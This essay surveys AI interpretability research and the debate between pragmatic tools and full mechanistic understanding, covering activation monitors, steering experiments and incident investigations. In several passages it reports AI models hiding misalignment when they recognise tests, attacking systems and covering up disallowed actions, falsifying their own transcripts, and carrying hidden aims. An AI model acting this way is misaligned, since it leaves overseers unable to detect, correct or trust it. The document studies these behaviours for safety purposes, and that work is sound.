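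The players' comments add some support. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then moved it back to the square where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king enough to justify a queen sacrifice in one possible continuation. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what it achieved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's moves, and two of four afterwards.

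Another concept involved gaining space instead of recovering lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but chose a different one in a later puzzle, so Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had not learned the concept. They suggest that people are used to prioritizing other considerations, such as king safety. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then rejected it.

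The study is encouraging evidence that people can learn some ideas from a system that surpasses them, but it doesn't show that they could learn most of its ideas. The researchers looked only for concepts that a single direction could represent, and kept only those that another network could learn. The students were also exceptional players with years of practice at learning from chess puzzles. For a new concept in biology or computer security, there might be no quick way to check a proposed answer, and few people might have the right expertise.

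### Capable models as interpreters

More capable models can take over some of the work of finding and testing explanations. AI agents already do this when they describe neurons or search for a model's hidden aim. The audit of Mythos 5.2 applies interpretability tools to whole transcripts on a scale that would be very difficult for people to match.

These systems are easiest to evaluate when researchers already know the answer. In those cases their record is mixed. Agents usually missed the hidden aim, but GPT-6 Astra greatly reduced Qwen's looping. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is harder to assess because no one has an independent record of when the model recognised a test and acted on it.

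Using an interpreter as capable as its subject can be risky. If the interpreter is a copy of the subject, it may fill gaps with its own guesses, as verbalizers sometimes do, and may conceal whatever the subject has learned to conceal. A weaker interpreter that has passed more safety tests may be less likely to deceive people, but it may not understand what it reads.

OpenAI's tests show how a weaker model can make mistakes as a monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol monitored the more capable Astra. In a test of whether models obtained the user's consent before acting, OpenAI's staff reviewed the monitor's apparent misses by hand. Most were disagreements between the monitor and the system that supplied the correct answers. In some cases, the user had given approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see. On impossible coding tasks, the monitor also wrongly flagged Sol for cheating because Sol's reasoning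 mentioned temporary workarounds that Sol had later removed.

People could find these mistakes because they could read the same text as the monitor. They can't read a model's activations this way, so they have to check another model's explanations of them indirectly. One way is to have the interpreting model predict the result of an experiment. If its explanation is that Astra attacked an outside target because it represented the exercise as simulated, weakening that representation should make the attack less likely. A second interpreting model could propose a different cause and an experiment for which the two explanations imply different results.

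Researchers could adapt Schut and colleagues' method as another check for concepts that people can't recognise. They would use an interpreter's proposed concept to choose training examples for another model, and see whether that model improves more than it would with random examples. A larger improvement would show that the concept is useful, but not that the interpreter has described it correctly. The grandmasters could check AlphaZero's ideas against their own understanding of chess, but for a concept beyond anyone's understanding, people would have only the test results.

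## Complete explanation or useful tools

In 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped treating a complete explanation of neural networks as their main goal. Some researchers think the teams gave up too early, and others think the goal was a mistake from the start. The disagreement is partly about what is possible and partly about what safety requires.

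### Google DeepMind's change of course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had moved from reverse-engineering networks to problems where it could measure progress. They now start from a proxy task, an objective test on today's models. Success must be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe.

Their work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) persuaded them. In the first half of 2024, they had mostly tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for any given purpose. They learned far more once they tested SAEs on practical tasks, including detecting harmful requests, where ordinary probes did better.

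The success they cite most prominently used a very simple method. Anthropic's usual tests had found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model recognised that it was being tested. The researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then steered the model against the difference. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda says that years of ambitious reverse engineering had contributed essentially nothing to this result.

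Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring code. Its developer needs to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses. In the companion post, Google DeepMind's team proposes collecting evidence about this one incident instead of trying to prove that the model is safe in general. The team considers interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise.

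Some of the team's methods don't use activations. To find out whether one sentence in a chain of thought mattered, researchers have the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. If 40 of the first set and 85 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence made success much more likely. This method works on long reasoning that would be very hard to trace token by token, though it doesn't show how the sentence had its effect.

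The best objection to this approach is that it may filter out important discoveries. One reader of the announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the related argument that interpretability has drawbacks simpler methods avoid, so if both are judged by the same score, only research that raises the score will survive, whether or not it improves understanding.

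Nanda allows for research driven by curiosity, but recommends looking for an objective test of the results after about two weeks. That schedule seems better suited to a new monitoring technique than to an idea like superposition, which took years to lead to anything practical.

### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic's team explained its own shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating activations into text was going well.

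The need had also become more urgent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 can each solve more problems without written reasoning than their predecessors could. Claude and other AI models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators wanted to know why.

Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text. They are meant to catch misaligned thinking that the model doesn't write down, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

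A monitor for rare misconduct has to be extremely accurate before anyone can rely on it alone. Suppose serious misconduct occurs in one task in 1,600, the rate at which OpenAI's simulation flagged GPT-6 Astra. Over 1.6 million tasks, a monitor that catches 90% of such cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks would catch 900 real cases, miss 100, and raise about 16,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 19 would be real.

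Such a monitor could still flag sessions for closer review. Google DeepMind proposes using linear probes as a first layer because they reuse the model's existing activations and so require very little extra computation. More intensive investigations would examine only what the probes flag. It is uncertain how well real monitors would work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

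These monitors fall well short of the goal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as vulnerability to jailbreaks. Such a scan wouldn't require a complete explanation of the model, so Anthropic can pursue it even if it abandons that aim.

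With 2027 about to begin, interpretability can't yet serve as a main defence, so it is a long way from reliably detecting most problems. It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had reached that goal, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Amodei also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. That bet is still open, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so reliable diagnosis in the 2030s could come too late.

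### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse transformers, replied to the move away from reverse engineering within days of DeepMind's announcement. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares using partial tools to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's full state and often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong.

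Gao's second argument is that if developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working on future models. If they could explain the mechanism, they could predict that a change in the next model will break the method.

Gao points to progress on small circuits as evidence. The 2022 study of how GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and left the MLPs unexplained. In weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because researchers trained the weight-sparse models to be easy to interpret.

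Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress towards full understanding. In one test, researchers replace a model's activations with values predicted from explanations of those activations, then check whether the model still performs as well. In another, called causal scrubbing, they replace activations with ones from other inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such tests. He takes this to mean that researchers have plenty of room to improve and should value rigour more. The scores also show how far the field is from full understanding. His next milestone is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

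The most searching reply to Gao concerns what "full understanding" would mean. No one could remember enough detail about a large model to answer every question about it. Someone who could look up the details for each question would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer, and other parts, such as backup heads, easily can. If they settled for a strong but incomplete argument, their goal would look much like DeepMind's.

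This reply seems right about large models, but there is still reason to want deeper explanations. Another commenter notes that using a partial tool to improve a model selects for problems the tool can't detect. Knowing the cause of a problem might let developers fix the problem itself, and that knowledge may be harder to evade.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* bases its case on how easy neural networks are to study. Biologists have made great progress with indirect and noisy measurements, while AI researchers can read every number in a network and repeat any experiment. The paper also cites orderly structure already found in networks. For example, Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes.

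Complete access makes experiments easier, but it doesn't reduce the amount there is to explain. Goodfire concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers could eventually explain. It argues that it's too early to give up, because by its estimate at the time, fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a financial reason to be optimistic. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Anthropic has invested in the company and that OpenAI considered buying it. In November 2026, Goodfire became one of four outside groups that agreed to place assessors inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but says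 the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised. The arrangement could still provide better evidence than Goodfire's essay if the assessors find problems that OpenAI's staff missed.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

In May 2025, before either team announced its change of strategy, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the search for mechanisms rests on a mistake. In their view, large neural networks are complex systems with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections, so researchers should study them at a higher level, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

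Their central argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably have done the same job.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed after early excitement. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset, but responded most strongly to quite different sentences in another. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent".

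That judgement is now out of date. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers used text translations of activations to find the faulty training examples that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer English messages in other languages. This doesn't refute the main argument, because the translations describe what a whole activation represents and don't trace a mechanism. The strategies that DeepMind and Anthropic later adopted are closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended than to what they criticised.

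Their preferred alternative is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It finds patterns across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change behaviour. Working at this higher level can still have unexpected effects. Steering towards calmness reduced misconduct in one Claude model and increased it in another, and it is hard to predict the effect on the next model without some account of the mechanism.

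### How far a network can be compressed

Whether a network has an explanation that people can use depends partly on its task. The small network that learned modular addition has thousands of weights, but a paragraph about Fourier transforms explains most of what it does, because the task follows a short rule. No short rule gives the capital of every country, so a model that can name them all has to store them, and any complete explanation of the model would have to list them.

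A complete explanation of a frontier model would therefore be enormous. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Labeling each one in ten words would take 10 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 228 years to read the labels, and would still not know how the concepts interact. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no one could keep such an explanation in mind.

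People use plenty of explanations that they can't keep in mind, such as the source code of a large program. These explanations are useful if each part makes sense separately and a reader can find the relevant parts. On the first point, Cammarata reports that neurons remain mostly readable in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and says he feels he mostly understands his improved version of InceptionV1. If this holds up, the parts of a network may be far simpler than one would expect from its size.

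Finding all the relevant parts may be harder. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether researchers could have a valid explanation for every small region of possible inputs but no single explanation that covers all inputs. Attribution graphs are already somewhat like this, since each explains a single prompt. An auditor with thousands of these graphs would still have to decide which one, if any, applies to a new prompt.

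### How much assurance safety needs

Researchers could agree on all of this and still choose different goals, because they want to use interpretability to make different decisions. An investigator who wants to know why a model inserted a security flaw needs good evidence about one event. A government deciding whether a model may operate military equipment autonomously needs to know that the model will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

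Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. If Nanda is right, interpretability can help with the investigator's question but can't settle the government's. Developers would have to combine several imperfect checks or withhold some kinds of authority from models.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how useful simple tools can be and where they are weak. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system wasn't running at the time, so in this case OpenAI may have needed an ordinary monitor more than a breakthrough in interpretability.

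But the agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. Activations would have been a separate source of evidence, but Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. Even with the activations, investigators might have struggled, because DeepMind's team says most existing techniques do poorly on agents and long chains of thought.

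### Results that should change minds

DeepMind's team says it can't rule out that ambitious reverse engineering would work with more time. By its own standard, the team should be persuaded if a mechanistic explanation beats probes, prompting and searches of the training data on a useful task chosen in advance, such as finding an unknown hidden aim. Evidence that models can learn to hide misconduct from every simple monitor should also make the team more interested in deeper explanations.

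Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. If the strictest tests still gave scores near zero for a model the size of GPT-1 after years of serious work, that would be strong evidence against his programme. One of his supporters judges its promise by what ten years of effort could achieve, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, so a few disappointing years would not be enough evidence against it.

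Hendrycks and Hiscott want support for the field to depend on its record. They worry mainly about unusual cases, so the most relevant result would be an explanation that correctly predicted a dangerous failure on inputs unlike any that researchers had studied. Testing Amodei's goal would require a larger version of the game in which teams looked for Claude Haiku 3.5's hidden aim, with many kinds of problems planted in frontier models. A high detection rate would support his optimism, though planted problems may be easier to find than accidental ones.
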